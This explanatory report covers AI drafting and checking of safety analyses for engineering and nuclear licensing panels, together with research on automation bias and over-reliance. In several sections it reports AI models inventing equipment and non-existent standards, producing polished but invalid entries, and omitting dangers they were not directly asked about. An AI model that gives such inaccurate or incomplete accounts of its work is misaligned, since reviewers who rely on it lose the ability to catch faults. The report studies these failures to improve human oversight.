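# Human reviewers and AI in engineering safety decisions: reporting faults clearly and avoiding over-reliance

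## What is an engineering review panel, and what does AI do in one?

An engineering review panel is a group of engineers or officials who examine a design, an analysis or a safety argument and decide whether to accept it. Industries where a mistake can kill people, such as chemicals, aviation, railways and nuclear power, rely on panels because designers have trouble seeing the faults in their own work. In the past few years, AI systems have begun to draft and check the documents these panels read and to flag problems. Most of these systems are large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to write and answer questions. People still make the decision, but the quality of their review now depends partly on how they treat the AI's output.

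### The main kinds of panel

A design review takes place at fixed points in a project, for example before a company orders parts or starts to build. The chair usually comes from outside the project. Specialists in relevant fields, such as structures, controls or software, read the requirements, drawings, calculations and test results, and question the designers. The reviewers decide whether the project may go on to its next stage and nearly always attach a list of actions.

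A HAZOP (hazard and operability study) is slower and more methodical, and can take weeks for a large plant. Perhaps five to eight people take part: a trained leader, a scribe, process and control engineers, and someone who runs or maintains the plant. They work through the piping and instrument diagrams one section at a time. The leader applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to flow, temperature or pressure, and the team asks how each deviation could arise and what would follow. The team then decides which deviations are dangerous, whether the existing protection is enough and what has to change.

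In an FMEA (failure mode and effects analysis) session, design, manufacturing and reliability engineers go down a parts list, record how each component can fail, rate how bad each failure would be, and decide which failures need work first. Some teams also use STPA (system-theoretic process analysis) to look for control actions that would be unsafe in some contexts, even when every component works.

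A safety board of senior engineers and managers sits above all this. They read a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and decide whether to accept the remaining risk. They seldom read the HAZOP table itself.

A regulator's licensing review does a similar job with legal force. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, staff specialists read an application chapter by chapter, send the applicant written requests for additional information, and write a safety evaluation that the licensing decision is based on. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent committee of experts, also gives an opinion. The NRC has narrowed that committee's reviews to "novel and noteworthy issues", according to its December 2025 web page *Licensing Efficiencies*.

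The panels rely on one another's work. The safety board uses the HAZOP, and the regulator uses the applicant's analysis. An error in an early table can pass through every later stage, and each later reader is further removed from the drawing that would expose it.

### Faults, failures, hazards and findings

A fault is a defect in a design, component or analysis that can lead to a failure, which is the loss of a required function. A hazard is a condition of a system that can lead to harm. For example, a pump may supply cooling water to a chemical reactor whose contents give off heat. A worn bearing in the pump is a fault, the pump stopping is a failure, and a vessel of hot, reacting liquid without cooling is a hazard.

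One row of a HAZOP table for this invented plant might read:

| Section | Deviation | Causes | Consequences | Safeguards | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling-water line to jacket | No flow | Pump stops; control valve closes | Temperature climbs, reaction runs away, vessel may burst | High-temperature alarm; relief valve | Add a low-flow trip that stops the chemical feed |

The matching FMEA row begins with the pump:

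| Component | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Controls | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling-water pump | Stops | Bearing seizes | Loss of cooling | Monthly vibration check | 9 | 3 | 4 | 108 |

The team rates severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10, with higher numbers for worse cases. A high detection score means that the problem is hard to spot in time. The priority number is the product of the three ratings, which for the burst vessel is 9 × 3 × 4 = 108. A small leak rated 3, 6 and 6 also scores 108, so a panel that reads only the priority number cannot tell the two apart.

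Analyses contain faults too. Suppose the high-temperature alarm in the HAZOP row takes its signal from the same thermometer that controls the cooling valve. If the thermometer sticks at a low reading, the controller closes the valve and the alarm stays silent, so the alarm does not protect against one of the causes listed in its own row. The table doesn't show that the alarm and the valve share a thermometer, so a reviewer has to check the instrument diagram to find the fault.

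A finding is a statement by a person or an AI system to a panel that something is wrong, missing or acceptable. "The alarm and the valve controller share a thermometer" is a finding. So is "safeguards adequate", which needs just as much evidence, though panels ask for that evidence less often. A miss is a real fault that a checker fails to report, and a false alarm is a report of a fault that does not exist.

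### Four terms for over-reliance

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines and procedures, have standard names for what can go wrong when people take advice from an automated system:

- Automation bias is the tendency to use automated advice in place of one's own search for and weighing of evidence. Example: a reviewer reads the AI's verdict "safeguards adequate" and never opens the instrument diagram.
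- Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its possible errors warrant, usually after it has worked well. Example: after two hundred sound rows, a reviewer starts to compare only one row in twenty with the drawings, although a single bad row could hide a burst vessel.
- An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it. Example: the AI checker passes over the shared thermometer, and the panel accepts the row.
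- A commission error is acting on automated advice that is wrong although evidence against it was available. Example: the AI recommends deleting the low-flow trip because "the alarm covers this case", and the panel deletes it with the diagram of the single thermometer in its pack.

Bias and complacency describe how a reviewer works, and omission and commission errors are the mistakes that can result. A fault the AI misses is not yet an omission error, because the panel may still find it. Skipping checks is complacent only when the possible errors warrant more checking than the reviewer does. Someone who checks one row in twenty from a tool whose errors are rare and harmless may be using their time well. To judge how much checking is warranted, a reviewer needs some idea of how often the tool is wrong and how serious its errors are.

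### What AI does in a review

The word "AI" covers several different jobs here, and each can mislead a panel in its own way.

When AI drafts the analysis, it writes the HAZOP rows or the licence chapter and reviewers correct them. Because they start from the AI's answer, they risk what psychologists call anchoring, in which a first answer pulls later judgement towards it even when people know it is unreliable.

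AI can also check a finished document against requirements and list the gaps. According to NRC slides on its work for 2026, the agency plans to use AI in acceptance reviews, which check early on whether an application is complete enough to examine. Because this kind of check only compares the document with the written requirements, a document can pass and still describe the plant wrongly.

AI can also diagnose faults from measurements. *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) describes a system called PRO-AID, which combines sensor readings with the plant's piping and instrument diagram. It gives each possible fault a prior probability, then updates the probabilities based on the symptoms. In outline, the updated odds of one fault against another equal their prior odds multiplied by how many times likelier the symptoms are under the first fault than the second.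 If a stuck thermometer is twice as common as a blocked pipe, but the readings are ten times likelier with a blockage, then the blockage is five times as likely as the stuck thermometer. Dave showed an example in which the team had deliberately added a bias to a sensor. Human reviewers can take the same kind of test with seeded faults, which are known errors deliberately placed in the material to measure whether reviewers catch them.

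Searching past records is probably the most common use of AI in nuclear work so far. The NRC opened an AI-powered search of its document archive to the public in January 2025, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About AI*. An engineer can ask whether a type of pump has failed before, and how. The danger is that an empty result looks the same whether no failure was reported or the search missed the relevant report.

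Finally, AI can raise objections during the discussion, for instance by asking what happens if the thermometer sticks. Dave's slides describe a related use of AI, mostly to settle questions rather than raise them. His team analysed more than 1,200 documents from advanced-reactor applications and concluded that 95% of the exchanges between applicants and the NRC involved no issue that would block approval. The team proposes that AI agents on both sides settle such questions, with formal requests still available for the rest. It estimates that this would take 15 months and $28 million, compared with seven years and $500 million for an earlier reactor design. Those figures cover time and money, but safety depends heavily on how reliably the agents would recognise the other 5%. Often nobody knows that a question is harmless until someone has asked it and read the answer.

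### How far this has gone in nuclear power

The clearest published example of AI drafting is a test that the US Department of Energy (2026) announced on 26 March. Everstar's tool Gordian converted a preliminary safety analysis of a generic high-temperature gas reactor into the equivalent part of an NRC licence application. Experts had prepared the analysis for the department's own approval process. The 208-page result took one day, and the department says a team usually takes four to six weeks.

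Gordian retrieves passages from source documents and cites them as it writes, following instructions that experts supplied for each step. One expert then evaluated the output for accuracy, missing information, consistency, grammar and structure. A department spokesperson told Nuclear News, for *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), that the reviewer had found it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first issue that engineers expect to correct. The spokesperson said one strength was that the tool had identified missing and inconsistent information in its sources, and one weakness was that it had trouble distinguishing a parameter's safety limits from its operating range. Suppose a coolant normally runs at 280 to 300 degrees and must never exceed 340. A draft that gives 300 as the limit, or 340 as a normal temperature, still reads well, and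 only someone who knows the correct values for that plant will notice the error.

The test supports the claim that AI can produce a usable first draft very fast, but it provides much less evidence about review. Neither account gives the number of errors in the draft, the share that the expert caught, or the hours spent checking. The comparison therefore sets one day of machine drafting against weeks of human work, without counting the work needed to bring the draft up to submission standard. In March, the department was still developing a scoring rubric. It also planned an AI "reviewing agent" to compare AI-written documents with NRC guidance, while its spokesperson told Nuclear News that the office wants AI to write drafts and experts to refine and review them. If that happens, the experts' main job will be catching errors, which the test did not measure.

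The NRC has gone more slowly with its own staff. Its chatbot SimplifAI, which answers questions from NRC documents, started in August 2025. By December the agency was trying its internal AI tool on an application for a uranium enrichment plant, and staff were using Microsoft's Copilot to look up precedents and compare documents, according to the NRC. The inventory in the NRC's *How We Are Using AI*, from January 2026, has four entries, two of them in use, and a statement that AI does not substitute for professional judgement. Basia Sall, the agency's chief data officer, told FedScoop, for *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026), that each entry bundles many uses, most of them still pilots. (Readers who look up newer NRC pages will meet the phrase "super intelligence". The NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that an executive order of September 2026 brought in the term,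 and that it means the same technology.)

In June 2026 Sall went further and said that AI was shortening review times, as Graham reported in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (2026). Shorter reviews alone are weak evidence for this claim, though it may well be true. The NRC completed its safety review for Kairos Power's Hermes 2 test reactor in 10 months instead of the planned 14, and issued the construction permit in November 2024, before SimplifAI existed. The NRC credits the reuse of environmental information from the previous Hermes review. It also lists 18-month deadlines under a 2025 executive order, earlier drafting of safety evaluations and a cut of at least 15% in planned review times. With so many changes at once, it is hard to tell how much AI has shortened reviews.

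A faster review also doesn't show that staff found the faults in the application. In September, Caroline Carusone, the NRC's chief AI officer, said she would count it as success if inspectors spent less time on administration, reviewers found information faster, and new employees could draw on decades of institutional knowledge. She also said that this must not compromise the quality or independence of decisions (Wilkinson, 2026, *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*). The gains she named are fairly easy to measure, but to know whether quality had held up, the agency would need something like a test with deliberately planted faults, or a later audit of what reviewers had let through.

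In August 2026, Atomic Canyon and several industry bodies launched the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) for operators of US nuclear plants. One of its two assistants answers plain-language questions from regulatory guides and technical reports, and the other finds relevant operating experience by meaning rather than keyword, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026). The six-month pilot included Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors. A troubleshooting assistant, due for a pilot later in the year, would move NIVA from searching records towards diagnosing faults.

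Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, said in Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) that the aim is to help workers do more, never to replace them. The company advertises its product as a way to spend less time searching. Nuclear Engineering International (2026) reported that NuScale, a reactor developer adopting a rival product, also expects to cut search times, by up to 80%. Search time does not measure how often an assistant returns the wrong record, or whether the engineer notices. Robert Austin of the industry research body EPRI was more careful when he presented the pilot to an NRC symposium in March. He warned on the first slide of *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (2026) that every screenshot shows "unverified output".

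Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an *IEEE Spectrum* article reporting that most of the 94 US reactors had accepted some offer of AI by October. The article adds that NIVA and its main rival report to humans and stay well away from plant operations. This prevents an AI system from opening a valve by mistake, but an engineer could still approve the wrong valve setting because the assistant's answer looked right.

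## What mistakes do AI-generated safety analyses contain?

In most published tests, AI-written safety analyses read well and contained useful material, but experts had to correct much of it. It is hard to say how much, because each test measured something different. In the HAZOP test with the clearest numbers, only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid. A review panel also needs to know what kinds of error to expect, because a reviewer can look up some errors, but omissions leave nothing in the text to check.

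### Four kinds of error in one HAZOP row

Take again the invented reactor whose contents give off heat, with a pump that sends cooling water through its jacket. Suppose an AI system drafts this row:

| Section | Deviation | Causes | Consequences | Safeguards | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling-water line to jacket | No flow | Pump stops. (Loss of instrument air is not a cause: the control valve fails open.) | Temperature climbs, reaction runs away | Standby pump P-102 starts automatically; relief valve | Train operators and maintain the pump regularly |

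The remark that the control valve opens when it loses the compressed air that moves it is wrong. According to its data sheet, this valve closes, so a reviewer can catch the error by checking the sheet. The remark would be right for most plants, because designers usually make cooling valves open when they lose air.

The action, training and maintenance, is reasonable but generic, because it would apply to any pump in any plant. It also fills the cell where the panel might otherwise have asked for a low-flow trip.

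The model made up the standby pump, P-102. The plant has only one cooling pump. This error is dangerous because the panel may decide that the line needs no more protection. It also takes longer to check than the valve, because the reviewer has to search the drawings to confirm that the pump is not there. The tag number makes it look as if someone has already read the drawings.

The row also omits a hazard caused by power cuts. The pump and the reactor's stirrer share one electrical supply, while the chemical feed has its own. In a power cut the pump and stirrer stop, the feed keeps running, and unreacted chemical collects in the vessel. When the power returns, the stirrer mixes it all at once, and the reaction can run away even though the cooling water is flowing again. A reviewer could check every word of the row against the piping diagram and still miss this hazard, because the shared supply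 appears only on the electrical drawings.

### How often entries are wrong

*Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini on the same piping and instrument diagram with the same prompt. Each model wrote whole HAZOP worksheets, which the researchers compared with one that experts had prepared. All four models scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' worksheet, but the share of valid scenarios was only 19% to 37%. A row can closely resemble an expert's and still link a cause to a consequence that the cause cannot produce, so a worksheet's resemblance to a good HAZOP gives a panel little evidence that the analysis is sound. The test used a single diagram, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the exact range probably doesn't carry over to other plants or newer models.

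In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) used more elaborate prompts, with several steps and worked examples, to analyse a portable water production system. Experts on the system judged the coverage, accuracy and usefulness of the output. The abstract, for the Safety-Critical Systems Symposium 2026, previews lessons about where AI tools help and where engineers still need caution, but it includes no error rate to compare with the figures from Lee and colleagues.

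Even a modest error rate can mean a lot of work, because the drafts are long. The workflow in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) produces about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes. If the range from Lee and colleagues applied to it, which nobody has shown, between 126 and 162 of those rows would be invalid. Liang and Sin relied on comparisons between workflows and on experts' qualitative opinions, because industrial HAZOPs with known correct answers are scarce.

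In a 2024 study, Charalampidou and colleagues found that about half of the unsafe control actions ChatGPT-4 generated for STPA needed expert correction. According to *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), an unsafe control action in STPA has five parts: the controller, the way the action goes wrong (such as missing, too late or stopped too soon), the action itself, the context, and the hazard it leads to. "Correction" could mean anything from rewording the context to deleting the entry. The figure is taken from *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026), which credits Lee and colleagues' HAZOP results to other authors, so anyone who wants to rely on it should check the original study. Siddique also cites Diemert and Weber's finding that 64% of a model's hazard-analysis responses contained useful information. The two figures are compatible, since an entry can be useful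 and still need correcting.

Human reliability analysis estimates how likely operators are to fail at an action that safety depends on. In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025) of the Institute for Energy Technology in Halden, Norway, tested Claude Opus 4.1 on IDHEAS-ECA, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) method for this kind of analysis. The model wrote two accident scenarios in which a steam generator tube ruptures at a nuclear plant, then analysed them. Two experts in the method reviewed the analysis.

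The model's analysis showed a lot of knowledge about nuclear plants but applied the method badly. It skipped the required operational narrative, timeline and task analysis. It listed six human failure events where the experts' comments imply about three, because it split up actions that analysts normally treat together. It also referred to "dominant failure modes" without calculating any probabilities. Hildebrandt and Arigi did not count the errors, and two scenarios are too few to give a meaningful error rate. The experts caught these mistakes because they knew the method's rules. A panel member who knows the plant well but not the method might miss most of them.

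The largest test of 2026 models concerns cars. Under the standard ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazardous event for severity, exposure (how likely the driving situation is) and controllability (how well people can still avoid the harm). A lookup table converts the three ratings into a safety level, from QM (no special safety requirements) through A, B and C to D (the strictest). In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 cases of unintended drive force or torque from industrial projects, with ratings from certified engineers. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 1,000 of the cases.

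GPT-5.5 had the best score for the safety level, a macro-F1 of 0.261, where 1 is perfect. Macro-F1 gives every level equal weight, so a model cannot score well by always choosing the most common level. A few hand-written rules scored 0.171, higher than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

A wrong rating can be too high or too low. In one published example, someone is crossing the road 33 metres ahead of a car that is already slowing from about 40 km/h. The engineers judged that the driver could probably avoid a collision and rated the case level B. The model treated the situation as nearly uncontrollable and rated it D, an error that would waste money but not reduce safety. Asking the models to write out their reasoning first made ratings that were too low much more common. The share of level A to C cases that they rated QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%, so a reviewer should not take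 a long written rationale as a sign that the rating is sound.

### Generic entries and invented details

*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering, including 29 on FMEA and 10 on STPA. Many of the papers tested models using only a prompt. They repeatedly reported generic or duplicate entries, weak mitigations, unstated assumptions and missed rare hazards. In the HAZOP test by Lee and colleagues, the safeguards leaned heavily towards procedures. A model can easily propose a procedure such as "operator to check the valve" for any deviation without knowing the plant.

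Sometimes an entry is generic because the model has answered a different question. *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), a set of slides from MIT, describes an early case in which a user uploads the STPA handbook and asks for the hazards of a telecommunications satellite. ChatGPT's list includes "Thermal Control System Malfunction", which is the failure of one part, but a hazard in STPA is a condition of the whole system. The slides conclude that none of ChatGPT's hazards complied with the handbook. An analysis that starts from failed parts tends to miss accidents in which no part fails.

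Even carefully tuned AI tools produce invented details. The Chemical Engineer's *AI's Journey to Becoming the Best Process Safety Engineer in the Room* reports that the developers of HAZOP.AI greatly improved its results by adjusting its instructions over a week. Some hallucination always remained, such as failure modes that were not credible and conclusions that the model's information could not support. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) adds that tools without safeguards cite safety standards that do not apply or do not exist.

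Errors are harder to spot when the model combines details of real plants into one that does not exist. In the Halden test, Claude gave 1,865 psig as the pressure at which emergency water injection starts and 585 psig as the pressure at which the main steam lines close. Both look like real settings, but they may come from different plant designs. This did no harm in the test, because the researchers had asked for a made-up scenario and supplied no plant documents. In a real analysis, a reviewer making a quick check might find each number plausible even though no plant has both settings.

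Supplying the right documents helps, but it does not control how a model uses them. In *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis*, Hildebrandt (2026) points out that a model can take a correct passage from a method report and apply it at the wrong step, or mix it with assumptions about the plant. He also warns that a polished paragraph can hide that no document supports a rating or a timing.

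### Missing hazards

The HAZOP and STPA rates above describe the entries that the models wrote. In symbols, the share of valid entries is

valid entries ÷ entries written,

while a panel also needs to know the coverage, which is

real hazards found ÷ real hazards that exist.

Every hazard listed in an AI-generated draft can be correct while the draft still omits others, such as a power cut. Nobody knows the total number of real hazards, so nobody can calculate exactly what share of them a draft has found. Researchers usually compare the draft with an expert's list instead, but experts miss hazards too. Siddique notes that nobody can verify, before a system goes into use, that an analysis has found every failure that could lead to harm.

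Comparison with an expert can expose some omissions. In the car test, the nine models mostly scored above 0.9 out of 1 for naming the people at risk, but none scored above 0.200 for matching the engineers' chain of events in its setting. An AI judge gave these scores, and its ratings agreed closely with those of certified engineers on a sample. Wu and colleagues found that the models often dropped circumstances such as road curvature, slippery surfaces, poor visibility and surrounding traffic. In one example, the engineers described a car that accelerates by itself on a downhill road and hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model wrote that the car accelerates on a straight road and hits the vehicle ahead. This account is plausible, but it omits the slope and the distance, which a reviewer needs to judge whether the driver could stop.

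AI models can also miss hazards that arise from a combination of readings. Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, gave five models, including ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 60 scenarios with sensor readings. The models were almost perfect when one sensor exceeded its limit, scoring 0.975 to 1.000, but they gave no precautionary warning when several readings were high together and each was still below its own limit. Most of the five are fairly old or small, but engineers will recognise the problem, because a plant can become dangerous without crossing any single alarm limit.

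### Models that leave out what nobody asked about

A model can also leave out a danger that its own input describes. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, showed this with experiments in June 2026. The idea comes from research on people, such as a study in which 83% of radiologists searching a chest scan for lung nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that the experimenters had added.

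Shin wrote 64 short radiology cases, each with a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding such as a collapsed lung under pressure. He gave every case to four models with three different instructions. The open instruction was to report all clinically significant findings, the focused one was to work up the nodule in detail, and the strict one was to report nothing but the nodule. For each model, the gap is the rate of reporting the dangerous finding under the open instruction minus the rate under the narrower one. It includes only cases where the model reported the danger under the open instruction, so that leaving a danger out is not confused with being unable to recognise it.

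Under the open instruction, the four models reported the dangerous finding nearly every time. Under the focused instruction, GPT-4o reported it in 8% of cases, GPT-4o-mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. GPT-4o's rate was about 92 percentage points lower than under the open instruction. Under the strict instruction, none of the models reported it.

The result from the focused instruction is more worrying than the zero, because that instruction is an ordinary request and doesn't forbid anything. In the case of the zero, the models were doing exactly what the user had told them to do. The models also completed the requested nodule work-up in 91% of cases, so a test that marked only the work-up would have given them high grades.

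Three stronger models, tried on 24 of the cases, differed sharply:

| Model | Dangerous finding reported under the narrower instructions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% to 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83% to 96% |

GPT-5 returned many empty answers, so its result under the focused instruction is based on only nine cases. In a further test, Opus 4.8 still reported the danger in 96% of cases when the prompt forbade any mention of other findings and counted such mentions as failures. Shin suggests that companies may weigh following instructions and reporting dangers differently when they train their models, though he did not test this.

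Answer length also seems to matter. When Shin added a single question about the nodule to a neutral request for a report, the average answer shrank from 1,770 characters to 189 and almost never mentioned the dangerous finding. With three questions, the answers grew longer, and Claude Haiku 4.5's answers included the danger again in 88% of cases, while the OpenAI models' answers still omitted it. A HAZOP prompt for one short row about one pipe closely resembles the single-question request, which led to the most omissions. Nobody seems to have tested this on a HAZOP, so it is only a reasonable suspicion that the same omissions would occur there.

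Shin also found a simple remedy. He gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 GPT-4o-mini's narrow reports and the original case descriptions, and asked it to flag any critical finding the reports had omitted. It recovered the dangerous finding in all 24 cases and raised three false alarms in 24 matched cases with no hidden danger. A panel should not expect the same success with every missing hazard, and two models can miss the same one. Shin's case descriptions stated the danger, so the second model only had to read and repeat it. To find the power-cut hazard, a model would have to obtain the electrical drawings, identify the shared supply and work out what happens when the stirrer restarts.

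The results also call for caution because Shin built the cases from templates and used two language models as judges, with his own spot checks, and because radiology differs from engineering. The effect was weaker in a parallel set of driving cases, perhaps because the hazards were easier to notice. Still, the gaps are large and the comparison within each case is sound, so the basic finding probably holds for the models he tested.

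### What better models would change

Newer models will probably make fewer of the errors that a careful reader with the right documents could correct. Tetteh and colleagues ran their STPA tool on its own design with different models and checked how many of 21 principles for safe analysis it recovered. A pair of models that included Claude Opus 4.8 recovered 18, and a weaker pair recovered 12. The check looked for matching phrases, which is weak evidence of the quality of the reasoning, but the result is consistent with Opus 4.8's results in Shin's experiment. The HAZOP and STPA error rates come from models that are now old, and the best current ones are likely to do better on the same diagram.

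Better inputs also reduce mistakes. *An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft* (2026) tested a language model on aircraft-engine faults. The model covered 34.3% of the relevant causal chains from its own knowledge and 70.6% after the researchers supplied FMEA knowledge. Its rate of hallucination fell by 19.7%. Because the model drew on the FMEA, it would most likely also miss any chain that the FMEA's writers had missed.

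Models do not always use correct information when they have it. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026) tested language models that received the output of a specialist fault-diagnosis tool. In 295 instances, the tool was right and the model, working alone, was wrong. After seeing the tool's answer, the models still failed to adopt the correction in 140 of these instances (47.5%). They less often abandoned a correct answer when the tool was wrong, doing so in 15 of 99 instances. More capable models may well make better use of a tool's correct answers, but connecting a model to a good tool does not ensure that it will use them.

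Some of the difficulty would remain with any model. No model can read a fact that nobody has written down, such as the night shift's habit of silencing the high-temperature alarm. Experts also disagree for legitimate reasons. Siddique observes that five experienced engineers will draw five different fault trees for the same system, so there is often no single correct answer to check a draft against.

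An AI-generated safety analysis can omit part of the plant even when software requires the model to complete every entry. The tool that Tetteh and colleagues built creates four slots for each control action on its list, one for each type of unsafe control action. The model has to fill each slot or explain why that type does not apply. The list comes from the model's own description of the control structure, so if that description leaves out the stirrer, the resulting table will omit it too but still look complete.

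With better models, reviewers would also encounter errors less often. At the share of valid rows that Lee and colleagues found, a reviewer finds an invalid row almost immediately and knows to keep checking. If 99% of the rows were valid, a 200-row worksheet would still contain about two invalid ones, but the reviewer might read a hundred valid rows before reaching the first.

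## Why do people stop checking a system that is usually right?

People check a reliable system less because their checks nearly always confirm that it was right, and because other work needs their attention. Some of this is sensible, since nobody has time to rework every row of a 200-row worksheet. But experiments since the early 1990s have found that people also accept errors they had the time and knowledge to catch, sometimes after looking at readings that contradicted the automated advice. Nearly all of these experiments used simulated cockpits and process plants, so their percentages do not apply to a panel reading documents, though the same mechanisms probably do. These mechanisms matter most with good tools, whose errors are rare.

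### The cockpit experiments

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave 40 people a flight simulation on a desktop computer. Over four 30-minute sessions, the participants tracked a target by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine checked for malfunctions. They were also supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed. The routine's reliability, the share of malfunctions it detected, stayed constant at a low or high level for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

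After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were catching far fewer failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. When monitoring was their only task, participants caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. They evidently knew how to spot a failure, but stopped looking when they had other things to do. Consistency may matter as well as high reliability, because the constant conditions included a routine with low reliability.

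Professional pilots make similar mistakes. For *Automation bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated flights in which they could make both omission and commission errors. At one point, the automated display warned of an engine fire that the other instruments did not confirm. The pilots generally shut the engine down, and some later remembered other signs of fire that had never appeared. If reviewers' memories work the same way, their later accounts of what they checked are unreliable.

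Researchers need a group that does the same task without automation to learn how many errors the automation causes. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes such an experiment, which she, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They had to follow a moving circle with a joystick, press a button when their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and press other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

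Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. They could have seen that each instruction was wrong by glancing at the gauges or the map.

On average, these students estimated that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They relied on it even though they underrated it, so a reviewer's low opinion of an AI tool is weak evidence that the reviewer checks it. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to make more errors.

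The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those who didn't. On the 88 events that the aid handled properly, students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses. On the other 12, by subtraction, they got about 5.6 right and the unaided students 11.8, a loss of about 6. If a mistake on one of those 12 events is more than about 1.8 times as harmful as a mistake on one of the 88, the aid does more harm than good. In a safety review, a fault that the tool misses could easily be that much more harmful than an average one.

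Skitka then tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Telling them that they must verify the aid's directives did not reliably reduce commission errors. Neither did displaying the word "Verify" with each directive or adding a second crew member. Explaining omission and commission errors to students reduced commission errors somewhat, but not omission errors. Students who had this explanation still followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training.

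### A process plant with a diagnostic aid

Dietrich Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology ran experiments that come closer to engineering work, because the automated aid diagnosed faults and participants could check each diagnosis against evidence. The participants were all engineering students, and they supervised a simulated life-support system that controlled the oxygen, pressure and temperature of a spacecraft cabin. Occasionally a valve leaked or stuck, or a sensor failed. The aid then raised an alarm, identified the fault and recommended what to do. If participants sent the wrong repair order, the warning light stayed red and they had to keep controlling the system by hand.

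The tank levels, flow rates and history graphs stayed hidden until a participant clicked on them, and disappeared again after ten seconds. The computer therefore had a log of every piece of evidence that each person opened. The researchers had also worked out in advance which readings someone needed to confirm or reject each diagnosis. The simplest faults needed two readings and harder ones three or four. The hardest needed two readings and two test actions, because two possible faults looked alike until someone intervened. The score for checking was

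necessary checks made ÷ necessary checks,

counting only what the person did between the alarm and the repair order. Suppose a diagnosis needs three readings and someone opens two of them along with five irrelevant ones. The score is two-thirds, although a plain count of clicks would make this person look unusually thorough.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports an experiment with 56 students. Fourteen worked without an aid, and the other 42 used one of three versions. The first gave only a diagnosis, the second also listed recommended actions, and the third also carried out those actions once the student confirmed them. The experimenters warned these 42 students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid was right about 18 faults in a row and wrong about the next.

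Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed its wrong diagnosis. The fault was not difficult to identify, since 13 of the 14 students without an aid did so correctly. The share who followed the wrong diagnosis ranged from 36% to 50% across the three versions of the aid, but the differences were not significant. However, Sarter and Schroeder found in 2001 that wrong advice about ice on an aircraft harmed pilots' decisions more when the aid also recommended a response, so it remains unclear whether recommendations make commission errors more likely.

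### Looking without seeing

Of the 18 students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened everything they needed to reject it. While the aid was right, participants made 93.5% of the necessary checks on average.

Students who caught the error spent more time than usual on each reading once the readings contradicted the diagnosis, while those who missed it spent the same time as they had on earlier faults, when the readings and the diagnosis agreed. Manzey and colleagues compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something in plain view, like the radiologists who did not report the gorilla in the chest scan.

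The explanation was uncertain, because these students might have noticed the contradiction and trusted the aid anyway. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested this with 88 more students in *Misuse of automation* (2010). The simulation stopped as soon as a participant accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. The researchers then asked what the participant had looked at and what the readings had shown.

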